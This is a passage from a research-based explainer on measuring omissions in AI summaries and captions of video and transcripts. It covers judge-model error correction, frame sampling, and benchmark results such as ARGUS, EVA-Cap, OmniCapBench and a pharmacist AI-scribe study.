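| Transcript only | 21.5% | 42.4% | 32.0% | 574 words |
| Full video and transcript | 27.5% | 43.0% | 35.2% | 688 words |
| Screenplay | 33.0% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 601 words |

The summaries in the first row were written without any pictures, so their visual recall of 21.5% is surprising. Pennec and colleagues attribute it to errors in checking ambiguous facts. Some of these facts may also have been easy to guess from the story. Either way, 21.5% is a better baseline than zero for judging how much a system gains from the picture.

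The classification is also rough. One of the researchers labelled 573 facts by hand. When the software classified a fact as visual, it was right 93% of the time, but it found only half of the visual facts. It classified the rest as textual, so textual recall partly measures how many visual facts a summary includes.

The prompt also made a large difference. Pennec and colleagues' detailed prompt told the model to pay attention to visual cues. When they replaced it with a plain request for a summary, visual recall fell from 33.0% to 20.6%, even though the summaries were about the same length and the screenplay still contained the visual information.

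A fact list made by people who watched the recording avoids the classification problem, because each entry is already labelled with its source. But averaging speech recall and picture recall can mislead when the sources contribute very different numbers of facts. The shop list has one fact from speech alone and seven from the picture alone. The summary "A guard accused a man of stealing an item" has a speech recall of 100% and a picture recall of zero, so its average is 50%, although it conveys only one of the twelve facts. Reporting the two figures separately, with the number of facts behind each, is clearer.

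### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Before relying on a judge model, the tester needs people to label a sample of its decisions. They read the summary and the fact, decide whether the summary conveys it, and don't see the judge's answer. Comparing the labels gives two figures:

sensitivity = conveyed facts that the judge marks as conveyed ÷ all conveyed facts

specificity = missing facts that the judge marks as missing ÷ all missing facts

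Low specificity is the greater danger when measuring omissions, because the judge gives the summary credit for facts it doesn't contain. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found an extreme case in which models checking feedback on students' computer programs recognised over 96% of valid feedback but under 25% of invalid feedback. The task is different, but a judge of summaries with similarly low specificity would miss most omissions.

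Some results are better. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a GPT-4o judge with human annotators on 522 summaries, using an expert auditor's labels as the standard. The questions were specific, such as whether the summary covered the customer's issue, and the judge scored higher than the annotators on almost every measure. This result is also a reason to check the human labels, for example by having two people label each item and settle their disagreements.

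Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to use these figures to correct a score. The judge's observed recall contains the conveyed facts it recognised and the missing facts it wrongly accepted:

observed recall = true recall × sensitivity + (1 − true recall) × (1 − specificity).

Rearranging this gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

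true recall = (observed recall + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.70, and reports a recall of 85%. The true recall is (0.85 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.98 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.55 ÷ 0.68, or about 81%, so the summaries omit about 19% of the facts rather than the reported 15%. Overall agreement with human labels is a poor guide to how well a judge finds omissions. This judge would agree with the labels on 93% of all facts despite missing 30% of the omissions, because most facts are present and it is good at recognising those.

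The corrected figure is also uncertain. With 100 labelled examples of conveyed facts and 100 of missing ones, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 86.5%, even if the judge has scored an unlimited number of summaries. Only more human labels would narrow it further. A random sample may contain few missing facts, so the tester can include more weak summaries to find enough of them. Labelling only facts that the judge marked as missing would be a mistake, because it would exclude omissions that the judge wrongly marked as conveyed.

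The correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. It divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a standard measure of test quality called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't distinguish conveyed facts from missing ones. With a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, J is 0.21, so any error in the observed recall becomes almost five times as large after correction.

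A judge may also be more lenient with one system than with another. This makes comparisons unreliable if a tester, to save labour, measures the judge on one system's output and applies the same correction to the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines this risk. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5. In one of the paper's comparisons, using a shared correction led to a confident conclusion in favour of the wrong model.

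The same thing can happen with summaries. Suppose two systems both have a true recall of 80% and the judge's sensitivity is 0.98 for both, but its specificity is 0.70 for system A and 0.90 for system B. The measured recall is then 84.4% for A and 80.4% for B. If the tester corrects both with A's figures, the results are 80% for A and 74% for B, so the correction widens a false gap from 4 points to 6. Each system therefore needs its own labelled sample. Each kind of fact needs one too if the tester wants to know whether a system omits silent events more often than spoken ones.

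The critical miss rate needs separate validation too, because the judge's errors accumulate across facts. If a summary conveys all ten critical facts, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.98 still has an 18% chance of marking at least one as missing, assuming independent errors. The simplest remedy is for people to check every summary the judge flags for a critical omission and a random sample of those it passes.

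### Comparing systems fairly

To compare systems at equal length, a tester can set a word limit, or ask each system for summaries of, say, 50, 100 and 200 words and compare recall at each length. Pennec and colleagues report the average length of each system's summaries. Gemini's were 20% longer with the video than with only the transcript, so part of its six-point gain in visual recall may come from the extra words. The screenplay summaries were shorter than those from the full video and still conveyed more, so extra length doesn't explain their advantage.

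Even when summaries are the same length, a system can fill the space with guesses. A guess that matches a fact on the list raises recall, while a wrong one doesn't lower it. In the experiments by Fox and colleagues, a score based only on the share of facts conveyed ranked notes with added or altered content below sound ones in 66% of pairs, compared with 94% for the best judge that gave one overall score. Recall should therefore appear beside a fabrication rate from a separate check. Combining them can hide a serious problem. For example, a summary that scored 0.4 for coverage but 1 for both factuality and chronology would have an overall QEVA score of 0.8.

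Finally, the recall score needs an accurate margin of error. If a tester checks 12 facts in each of 50 recordings, she has 600 verdicts, but they aren't independent, because a noisy soundtrack or a badly placed camera can cause a summary to miss several facts from the same recording. If the verdicts were treated as independent, a recall of 81% would have a margin of about 3 points either way. With a correlation of 0.2 between verdicts from the same recording, the margin is nearly 6 points.

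Fox and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole consultations. For video, the tester would draw 50 recordings at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and take all the facts and summaries for each. She would calculate recall, repeat both steps thousands of times and report the range containing the middle 95% of results. When she compares two systems, their summaries of the same recording should stay together in each draw. To include the judge's uncertainty, Fiedler also resamples the human-labelled examples.

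### Looking for omissions without a fact list

Making a fact list takes time, so researchers have tried to find omissions using only the source and the summary. In an early attempt in 2022, Zou and colleagues collected six models' summaries of chats, emails, meetings and customer service exchanges, and labelled the parts of each dialogue that a human summary covered but the model's didn't. Three annotators checked 1,000 sets of labels and accepted 95% on average. Even with the better models, at least 70% of summaries omitted something. The standard was strict, though, since a summary counted even if it left out only that a friend was a psychologist.

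They then trained models to find the omitted parts without seeing the human summary. The best F1 scores were about 50% in most collections and 41% for meetings, which were the longest. Omissions were also harder to find in summaries from better systems. The models scored up to 56% on chat summaries from the weakest system but no more than 38% on those from one of the strongest. The models were small by current standards, but the pattern makes sense because a good summariser already includes the obvious facts.

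Later tests measured whether general-purpose models notice omissions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and had them list what was missing from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71% on this task, which an ordinary file-comparison program would do perfectly.

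Spotting additions was much easier. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they tried scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. They suggest that omissions are harder to spot because these models relate parts of a text through a mechanism called attention, and a gap contains nothing to attend to. Putting a marker wherever a line was missing raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. But someone checking a summary can't add such markers without already knowing what is missing. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better, but a summary rewords its source, which makes comparison harder than matching lines.

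A model that finds more omissions may also propose more unsupported additions. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues with lists of acceptable answers, the largest model found 37.5% of the planted omissions, while two smaller ones found 10 to 15%. But the largest model also proposed between five and six unsupported additions for each list that was already complete, compared with about one for the smaller models.

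Fox and colleagues had more success by making the model write its own fact list. One of their methods uses separate steps to extract facts from the transcript, grade their importance and check each against the note. It caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of sound ones. The other uses a single prompt to have the model list the facts and then check them, with plenty of room for reasoning. It caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost, but it returns only a score, while the stepwise method identifies the missing fact.

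Neither method transferred well to notes from commercial products. On 174 notes in which a review panel had confirmed no errors, the stepwise method flagged 22.4% and the single prompt 44.2%. Some of these flags may be correct, since the panel could have missed omissions, but the thresholds need to be reset for each new kind of summary. Such methods are also hard to test. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks lacked labels for whether a response was complete, so its own tests relied on approximate labels.

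Lin and colleagues use clinicians' past decisions instead of writing a fact list. Their detector, OmitEHR, is trained on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used, and it predicts which sentences of a patient's record a clinician would include. It then flags high-scoring sentences that the AI summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed its suggestions for 25 hospital stays without knowing which method had produced them. OmitEHR found an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed, compared with 3.3 for a method built entirely on language models. Like the pyramid method, though, it will tend to miss the kinds of fact that people usually leave out of summaries.

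## What benchmarks of video summaries and captions have found

Most video benchmarks that report an omission rate test captions, which describe everything in a clip in detail, rather than summaries. Models left out a lot in these tests, even though they had no need to drop facts for brevity. The missing facts were therefore mostly ones that the model didn't detect or didn't treat as worth mentioning, and those are unlikely to appear in a shorter summary by the same model.

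### ARGUS

Rawal and colleagues built their benchmark, ARGUS, from 500 videos averaging 26 seconds. Each video had a detailed reference caption that people had written or corrected. The researchers asked 23 models to describe each video "in great detail", normally giving them 16 frames. GPT-4o then judged whether each sentence of the reference caption followed from the model's caption. A sentence that didn't follow counted as an omission. To measure fabrication, the researchers reversed the comparison.

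Both scores range from 0 to 100%, and lower is better. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, scoring 41% for fabrication and about 60% for omission. Most of the other models also omitted more than they fabricated. Rawal and colleagues ran the commercial models in February 2025, so these scores are now mainly a historical baseline.

The omission cost is the model's penalty divided by the largest penalty it could have received. Actions that the model reported add very little to that maximum, so an omission cost of 60% doesn't mean that the model missed 60% of the sentences. Suppose a human caption has ten sentences and the model conveys six of them, including three about actions, all in the right order. It has missed 40% of the sentences, but its omission cost is 4 ÷ 7.3, or 55%.

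The comparison between omission and fabrication is also uneven. The human captions were about twice as long as the average model caption, which made it hard for a model to cover every sentence. And the judge could count a true detail as a fabrication if the human caption didn't mention it. When 26 graduate students reviewed a sample of the judge's fabrication verdicts, they agreed with 91% of them on average. They didn't review the omission verdicts.

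Models that wrote longer captions didn't omit less. A model's average caption length had a correlation of only 0.09 with its omission cost, but 0.32 with its fabrication cost. Some models evidently used their extra words to describe things that the human captions didn't contain. These correlations are across models, so they don't show what would happen if one model had to write less.

Giving the models more frames reduced omissions. When Rawal and colleagues raised the number of frames from 2 to 64 on 50 of the videos, the omission cost fell for all five models they tested. The improvement ranged from 1.8% for SmolVLM2, a small model, to 9.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In a 26-second clip, 64 frames is more than two per second, so gaps between frames can't explain most of the remaining omissions, though they could matter much more in a long recording.

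One of the videos is a pasta commercial in which a boy cooks for a woman. At the end she eats the pasta and salutes him, and he bows. Gemini 2.0 Flash left all of this out. It also reduced the recipe, which calls for two cups of water and eight minutes of cooking, to "a handwritten note that contains instructions". The ARGUS score doesn't distinguish between these omissions, although few readers would need to know about the bow and anyone who wanted to cook the pasta would need the recipe.

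### Counting missed events

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *video-SALMONN 2*, score captions against a list of "atomic events", which are single things that a viewer can see or hear. People described 483 clips lasting 30 to 60 seconds, GPT-4o split the descriptions into events, and people corrected the lists. The average clip has 34 events. A judge model counts the events that a caption leaves out, the events it describes wrongly, and the events it mentions that aren't on the list. From these counts come two rates:

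miss rate = events left out ÷ events on the list

fabrication rate = (events described wrongly + events not on the list) ÷ events on the list

An event described wrongly doesn't count as missed. If a clip showed a man paying for an item and the caption said he was returning it, the error would raise only the fabrication rate, even though the reader wouldn't learn about the payment. The miss rate therefore understates how many listed events a reader wouldn't learn about.

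Shi, Hou and colleagues (2026) give newer results for this test set in *EVA-Cap*, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer questions about another set of videos, Daily-Omni, using only each model's captions. The table shows five of the 13 models they tested.

| Model | Miss rate | Fabrication rate | Daily-Omni questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-Cap | 17.6% | 17.0% | 56.1% |
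| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.1% | 13.3% | 60.2% |
| video-SALMONN 2 | 21.2% | 17.6% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 32.0% | 13.6% | 17.5% |
| HumanOmniV2 | 49.2% | 12.3% | 8.2% |

EVA-Cap, the model that Shi and colleagues trained, had the lowest miss rate of the 13 models. Video-SALMONN 2 missed only slightly more events, but its captions supported far fewer correct answers. Many of the questions depend on how sounds and images relate, which a caption can leave out even when it mentions both.

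### Whether models that fabricate less omit more

HumanOmniV2 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 13 models and the highest miss rate. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which some models avoid fabrications but leave out many events. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the two rates works out at about −0.5. In ARGUS, the correlation between fabrication and omission was positive, at 0.65, so models that fabricated less usually omitted less too.

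Part of the conflict comes from how the rates are defined. ARGUS compares a model's fabrications with the length of its own caption. The atomic-event test compares them with the number of events on the list, so a model can lower its fabrication rate by writing less. For every 100 listed events, HumanOmniV2 left out 49 and made about 12 fabrications. This means that between 19% and 24% of the events it mentioned were fabrications, depending on how many of the 12 were listed events described wrongly. The same calculation gives 17% to 21% for EVA-Cap. HumanOmniV2 therefore mentioned far fewer events than EVA-Cap without being more reliable about the ones it mentioned.

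ARGUS includes a possible example of a trade-off between fabrication and omission. LLaVA-NeXT-Video DPO had a fabrication cost of 45%, close to those of the commercial models, but an omission cost of 85%. Its developers had used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to produce the preferred one. Rawal and colleagues suggest that the model avoids uncertain content. The version without this training had a fabrication cost of 59%, so the training may well have reduced fabrication. But the researchers plot that version's omission cost without giving a number, and it may have been nearly as high, so the 85% alone doesn't show that the training increased omission.

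*OmniCapBench* (2026) provides better evidence. In this benchmark of 786 videos, models list the people, objects, places, shots and sounds instead of writing a paragraph. A judge scores the descriptions for recall and precision (how well the reference supports what the model wrote).

| Model and subject of description | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, people and objects | 51.5% | 57.1% |
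| Gemini 3.1 Pro, people and objects | 43.8% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, places | 56.8% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, places | 51.8% | 75.6% |

The newer model's descriptions were more accurate but less complete. Writing less at the same level of accuracy wouldn't have raised its precision, because precision depends on what the model wrote. The two versions differ in many ways, so the results don't show which change made the descriptions more accurate but less complete. For the short stretches of action within a shot, the two models had almost the same recall and precision.

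All nine models in the main comparison had lower recall than precision for people and objects, for places, and for short stretches of action. Much newer models therefore also tend to omit more than they fabricate, as Rawal and colleagues found with older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer Google's latest model, so current scores may be higher.

### Training models to miss less

Because software can compute the miss rate, developers can also train a model to lower it. Tang and colleagues had their model write two captions for each training video and used a judge to compare both with the event list. When one caption had clearly fewer errors, they trained the model on the pair using direct preference optimization (DPO). After six rounds, their model, video-SALMONN 2, missed 10.0% of the events in the test clips, compared with 23.3% for the model they started from. Its fabrication rate also fell,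 from 27.4% to 12.9%, which is good evidence that a model can omit less without fabricating more.

The original model received only pictures, so some of the improvement came from adding sound. *Enhancing Multimodal LLM for Detailed and Accurate Video Captioning* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the research, separates the steps. Adding sound and training on good captions lowered the miss rate only from 29.8% to 26.7%. The later stages, mostly DPO, lowered it to 6.9%.

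That figure was for captions of whole clips. When the model had to describe a particular part of a clip, it missed 22.2% of the events. Gemini 1.5 Pro had marked when those events began and ended, so some of the difference may come from errors in its timings. Still, a model that misses few events in whole clips may leave out more when it describes the few seconds a reader cares about.

The miss rate also depends on the judge. Tang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 both to choose the better captions during training and to score the finished model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, Shi and colleagues measured a miss rate of 21.2% for video-SALMONN 2, more than twice the original figure. But the improvement probably didn't come only from using the same judge for training and testing. When Tang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B instead of GPT-3.5 as the training judge in the first round of DPO, and still scored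 the test with GPT-3.5, the miss rate was almost the same (14.3% instead of 13.8%). People who compared 180 pairs of captions also rated video-SALMONN 2 above GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Training a model to improve a score can have side effects that the score doesn't measure. In the 2024 experiments, Tang and colleagues found unnatural text, such as meaningless or repetitive sentences, in 12% of captions after seven rounds. Some models kept high benchmark scores despite this. The researchers had to discard the faulty captions and retrain an earlier version of the model on the good ones. When a model is trained to omit less, reading a sample of its output can therefore reveal problems that the miss rate doesn't show.

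Most of EVA-Cap's improvement on Daily-Omni came from training on more complete captions. Shi and colleagues first trained the model on 63,000 captions that covered both sound and picture, which raised the share of Daily-Omni questions that could be answered from its captions from 12.4% to 50.1%. Directly rewarding the model for covering more events raised the share to 53.8%, and adding rewards for matching sounds to images and actions to the right person raised it to 56.1%.

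Gemini 2.5 Pro revised those training captions and also made the lists of events used to check them. Shi and colleagues discarded any caption that covered less than 80% of its list, but an event that Gemini didn't detect could be missing from both the caption and the list.

### How much of the sound survives

Like plain recall, a single miss rate can hide the loss of an entire source of information. The test clips compiled by Tang and colleagues contain an average of 34 events each, of which only about six are audible and fewer than two are sounds other than speech. A model that described every visible event but ignored the sound would have a miss rate of about 18%. Shi and colleagues reported roughly the same rate for EVA-Cap and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can both process sound.

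In Tang and colleagues' comparison, a version of GPT-4o that received only pictures missed 17.0% of events, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received both pictures and sound, missed 21.8%. Judged by the overall miss rate alone, the model without sound looks more complete. They also found that Qwen2.5-Omni often left out speech and other sounds even though it could process them.

*OmniCapBench* scores sound separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% for dialogue but 41% for describing other sounds, and the other models showed a similar gap. The size of the gap is uncertain because every model's published dialogue score is identical to its score for identifying the speaker, so one set may have been copied by mistake. The low scores for other sounds are still a concern for recordings in which an alarm, a crash or a gunshot matters.

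These scores cover only sounds that the judge could match with an entry in the model's list. Seed2.0, a ByteDance model, received the highest dialogue score, 92%, although it listed almost no sounds and its F1 score for finding sounds at the right time was under 5%. Leaving out a sound doesn't lower a model's score for describing the others, so a tester needs to look at the F1 score too.

A model may list a sound without connecting it to the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 score was 63% for finding sounds and 51% for linking them to the right shots. *AVSCap* found the same weakness in 13 models. Because of it, a caption of the shop recording could fail to show whether the payment or the accusation came first.

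### Longer recordings

The longest clips in the atomic-event test last one minute. About 61% of the videos in *OmniCapBench* are under a minute, and none is longer than five minutes. Meetings and medical consultations usually last much longer.

*SONIC-O1* (Radwan, Emmanouilidis and colleagues, 2026) tests summaries of recordings up to an hour long. Its 231 videos include medical consultations, job interviews, court hearings and emergencies. Each model writes a summary of up to 300 words, which GPT-5-mini scores from 0 to 10 by comparing it with a reference summary. Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 7.07. Qwen3-Omni, the highest-scoring model with freely available weights, averaged 5.72.

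Scores were lower for longer recordings. Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 8.16 for videos under five minutes, 6.11 for those of five to 20 minutes, and 6.63 for those of 20 minutes to an hour. Qwen3-Omni's averages were 6.64, 4.95 and 4.87. Since the word limit stayed the same, summaries of longer recordings had to leave out more. The scores combine omissions with other faults, so it's unclear how much of the decline came from lost facts.

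Radwan and colleagues compared summaries made with and without sound on three of the topics. Adding sound raised Qwen3-Omni's score from 4.46 to 6.84, whereas increasing the number of frames from 16 to 128 made little difference. In ARGUS, more frames reduced omissions for every model tested. Much of this contrast is probably due to the material, because ARGUS tests visual details and the recordings Radwan and colleagues used are largely conversation. Their reference summaries may also contain few purely visual facts, so a model would get little credit for finding them.

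Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the reference summaries. Experts then watched each full video and corrected the draft, but an editor working from a fluent draft may overlook what it omits. Gemini 3.0 Pro may also benefit if it tends to select the same facts as 2.5 Flash.

Radwan and colleagues also compared scores by the apparent race of the people in the videos. Gemini 3.0 Pro's summaries averaged 7.05 for recordings with Asian participants and 6.02 for those with Black participants. For five of the eight models tested, a gap between these two groups remained when the researchers compared recordings on the same topic. They didn't control for length, accent, background noise or video quality, so the cause is unclear. A score for a whole summary also doesn't show whose statements the summary left out.

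*HAVEN* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) tests more directly whether models pick out the same moments as people do. It combines six collections of videos in which people had marked the most important frames. Models had to choose 15% of the frames, and the best one, VideoLLaMA3, found 32% of those that people had marked, compared with about 15% for random choice. The models' written summaries got similar scores for how closely they matched a reference text, so those scores gave little sign of differences in what the models had selected.

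A model can miss a marked frame without missing a fact, because the next frame may show the same thing. Shi and Zhang's other test avoids some of this problem by having models rank longer shots by importance. GPT-5.2's ranking correlated only 0.21 with the human one, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and most of the other models did worse. People also disagree about importance, so a perfect score isn't realistic, but a correlation this low suggests that models and people differ a good deal in what they treat as important.

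HAVEN is less useful for measuring which facts a written summary omits. Language models wrote its reference texts, and people checked the texts for only 15 videos. Two people rated each of these texts, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was no better than chance on nine of the 11 measures. Kappa is unstable when most ratings are high, as they were here, but the check is still too small to establish that the texts contain everything important.

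### What a miss rate means for a reader

The benchmarks are good evidence that models leave out many details, and they are useful for comparing models on the same test. They are much weaker evidence of how often summaries mislead people, mainly because they count minor and important details equally.

An event list that Tang and colleagues publish for a clip about whale sharks illustrates the problem. A narrator's explanation that the whale shark is the world's largest living fish counts as one event, and so does the name of a video-editing website in the corner of the picture. The list also has two entries for a diver swimming near the shark and two for the background music, one when it is first heard and one when it continues. A caption that left out the narrator's explanation would therefore lose fewer marks than one that left out the music.

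EVA-Cap's miss rate was 17.6%. If critical facts were missed at the same rate as other events, and independently of one another, a caption of a clip with three critical facts would have a 44% chance of missing at least one. The true figure could be much lower, because models often cover important facts better than minor ones. It could also be higher for facts that are brief, silent or audible only in the background. None of these benchmarks marks the facts that would change a reader's decision, so the true figure can't be worked out from the published scores.

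Even a caption with a fairly low miss rate may not contain what a particular reader wants to know. Gemini 2.5 Pro's captions missed 18.1% of listed events. When Shi and colleagues used the model's captions to answer questions from another benchmark, WorldSense, only 33.8% of the answers were correct. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the videos were different and some questions were difficult. But answering a specific question is closer to how people use a summary than matching a long list of events is.

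The longer the recording, the less a miss rate reflects what a reader needs. If the 20-minute shop recording had as many events per minute as Tang and colleagues' clips, its list would contain about 800 events. A short summary would have to omit nearly all of them, and omitting the payment would raise its miss rate by only about an eighth of a percentage point.

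## Finding the stage at which a fact was lost

The right fix for a missing fact depends on why it is missing, which a miss rate doesn't show. If the payment in the shop recording happened between two sampled frames, changing the instructions won't recover it. If the model detected the payment but treated it as unimportant, giving it more frames won't help.

### Three checks for each missing fact

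The tester first checks whether the fact was in the frames or transcript the model received. This takes no further model runs, because the fact list records when each fact occurs and whether it is in the picture or the sound. If the system passes text from one model to another, the tester should save those texts too. If an image description mentions the payment but the final summary doesn't, the last model dropped it.

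Next, the tester gives the model the same input and checks whether it can answer a direct question about the fact, such as "What, if anything, did the man do at the till?" Finally, the tester asks for a much longer summary of that input, say 1,000 words instead of 100, and looks for the fact there.

| In the frames or transcript? | Correct answer to a direct question? | In a longer summary? | Likely explanation |
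|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The model never received the fact |
| No | Yes | Either | The model guessed, or inferred the fact from something else |
| Yes | No | No | The model didn't perceive the fact |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model can find the fact when asked, but gives it very low priority |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model perceived the fact but didn't select it for the short summary |

Models' answers vary from run to run, so it is better to repeat the last two checks several times and record how often the fact appears. The input also has to stay the same between checks. In Google's agentic mode, for example, a question about the till could lead the model to view frames that it did not view when asked for a summary. A correct answer would then show only that the model could have found the payment.

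The main weakness of the direct question is that the model may guess. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) reports that models still answered 99% of questions when they received them without the video. When the prompt offered two possible answers, they chose the right one about half the time, as they would by chance. Allowing them to decline made a large difference, and two small models then refused nearly every question.

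Allowing refusals doesn't completely solve the problem, because a question can also suggest its own answer. A tester can therefore ask about the real event and a false alternative in separate runs, such as "Did the man pay at the till?" and "Did the man return an item at the till?" In one such test with the video present, every model accepted the correct suggestion at least 94.5% of the time, and acceptance rates for wrong suggestions were 51 to 97 percentage points lower. A model with a 51-point gap must have accepted more than 40% of the wrong suggestions, so a single "yes" from it would be weak evidence.

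### What the sampled frames can catch

With n evenly spaced frames over T seconds, the frames are T/n seconds apart. An event that lasts d seconds appears in at least one frame if it is under way when a frame is taken. If it is equally likely to happen at any time,

probability of catching the event = min(1, dn/T).

The probability that 16 frames from the 20-minute shop recording include the five-second payment is 5 × 16 ÷ 1,200, or 6.7%. It rises to 27% with 64 frames and 40% with 96. Catching the payment for certain takes 240 frames, one every five seconds. At Gemini's default of one frame per second, about five frames would show it.

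The formula helps testers choose a sampling rate before anyone knows what the recording contains. Once the tester knows when the payment happened, the payment is either in the sampled frames or not. Running the same system again won't change that, but moving all the sampling times by a few seconds might.

One frame of an event may not be enough to show what happened. A picture of a man standing at a till with a card in his hand doesn't show whether he paid. The system would need 480 frames to guarantee two pictures of the payment.

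*OneVision-Encoder* (2026) gives a real example, a 130-second cooking video in which some of the important moments are brief pours, including one between seconds 38 and 39. Sixteen evenly spaced frames would have about a 12% chance of catching a one-second pour. According to *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (2026), even strong models can't reliably infer an unusual event from the frames on either side of it.

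Many leading models still take frames at fixed intervals, as *LENS* (2026) points out. *LENS* instead chooses frames that are relevant to a question, which raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on a set of questions about videos from 53.3% to 60.7%. This kind of method has much less to search for when the request is for a general summary. *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling* describes a method that doesn't need a question, because it looks for the main content of each shot and brief departures from it. TikTok uses this method to moderate videos and detects substantially more short-lived harmful content as a result.

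A system that picks unusual-looking frames can also end up with irrelevant ones. *Select, Compress, Reinvest* (2026) describes a review of 93 wrong answers from a system that chose eight frames per video. With a model's help, reviewers sorted the failures by cause, such as missing evidence, a frame from slightly the wrong moment, or a wrong answer despite adequate frames. The most common problem they noted was that several of the eight frames showed something distinctive but irrelevant, such as a title card or a request to subscribe. The 93 cases weren't a random sample, so the review doesn't show how common each cause is overall.

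### When the frames contain the event

In ARGUS, every model tested omitted less when given more frames, but many facts are lost after sampling. *Moment-Video* (2026) tests questions about very brief events. With 64 evenly spaced frames, the samples included 582 of 609 events (96%), but three recent models answered only 10 to 24% of the questions correctly. When given every frame of the source video for 43 questions, the models got 5, 9 and 13 right, so most of these failures were in perception or interpretation. Two methods for choosing better frames didn't consistently help, and both included fewer of the events than even spacing did.

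*The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) found a much larger benefit from supplying the right frames. In a test with computer-generated videos of a bouncing ball, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 19.5% to 68.6% when the model received three frames centred on each bounce. This result is an upper limit on what better sampling could achieve, since someone had already located every bounce. The model may also have worked out the number of bounces from the number of groups of frames.

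The two results are compatible because many real events, unlike a bounce, are hard to recognise even with the right frames. A tester can check a missing fact the same way, by giving the model a short clip around the event. If the model still can't describe the event, more frames probably won't fix the summary. But the clip has to include enough context. In another of the bouncing-ball study's tasks, the model had to track a changing state, and frames of the changes alone left out information it needed. Likewise, a clip of the payment alone couldn't show that it came before the accusation.

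### Summaries made with and without the picture

Another way to find the source of a loss is to run the same system on the transcript alone, the frames alone, and both together. Patel, Ozyildirim and colleagues (2026) did this in *LVSum* with 72 videos averaging 16 minutes. Up to ten people marked the most important segments of each video, described them briefly and rated their importance. Models had to select and describe segments totalling no more than 15% of the video. The table shows how well each model's ranking of moments agreed with people's, measured by Kendall's tau.

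| Model | 96 frames | Transcript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.062 | 0.089 | 0.101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.089 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.046 | 0.073 | 0.064 |

The scores look low partly because people disagreed about what mattered, with an agreement of only 0.134. The transcript was more useful than the frames for all three models. Adding frames to the transcript helped two of them but made Qwen's ranking worse, so adding frames can make a model worse at identifying what matters in the speech.

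Gemini's results are the easiest to interpret, because it selected 12 to 14% of the video in all three conditions. Opus selected 27% when given either source alone and 42% when given both, so some of its improvement may come from selecting more of the video.

The comparison also favours speech. A transcript has every word, while 96 frames over 16 minutes is one picture every ten seconds. Nearly all the videos also had narration or dialogue. With frames alone, Gemini's score rose from 0.036 with 24 frames to 0.056 with 64, but only to 0.057 with 128, so sparse sampling doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

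One of the videos is atmospheric music over a nearly static image. People marked the moments when the drums sped up, when the music slowed and when it faded out. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the image instead and missed all of them. Patel and colleagues present this as a failure to select the important content, but the models received only frames and a transcript. Unless the transcript described the music, the model that wrote the summary had no information about the changes in tempo.

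In other recordings, much of the important information is in the picture. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, had ten pharmacists act out interviews about a patient's medicines while recording with camera glasses. Gemini 2.5 Pro then filled in a form from each recording. Across 100 test interviews, the forms had 2,160 pieces of information to complete. With video and sound, the system made 46 errors: ten omissions and 36 incorrect entries.

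The researchers then ran the same 100 recordings through the system with sound only. It made 410 errors, including 358 omissions.

| Information | Correct with video and sound | Correct with sound only |
|---|---|---|
| Patient details | 96% | 91% |
| Name of medicine | 98% | 80% |
| Strength and form | 97% | 28% |
| Dosing directions | 99% | 91% |
| Reason for taking it | 99% | 99% |
| Clinical notes | 98% | 99% |
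| All | 98% | 81% |

This is strong evidence that most of the extra omissions were of facts the model never received. The model and recordings were the same with and without the picture. The largest loss was in the strength and form of medicines, which are printed on the packet but which people don't always read aloud. Removing the picture made no difference to how often the summaries omitted the reasons for taking a medicine, which have to come from the conversation.

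The ten omissions with video had a different cause. The system also produced a transcript and selected images for pharmacists to check, and Menz and colleagues could recover all ten missing facts from them. The information had therefore reached the system, which failed to read it or enter it in the form.

The difference between video and sound may be smaller in practice, because the interviews were simulated, with good lighting and the medicine packets always present, and the researchers had refined their instructions using only video. The system also marked the omitted information as missing.

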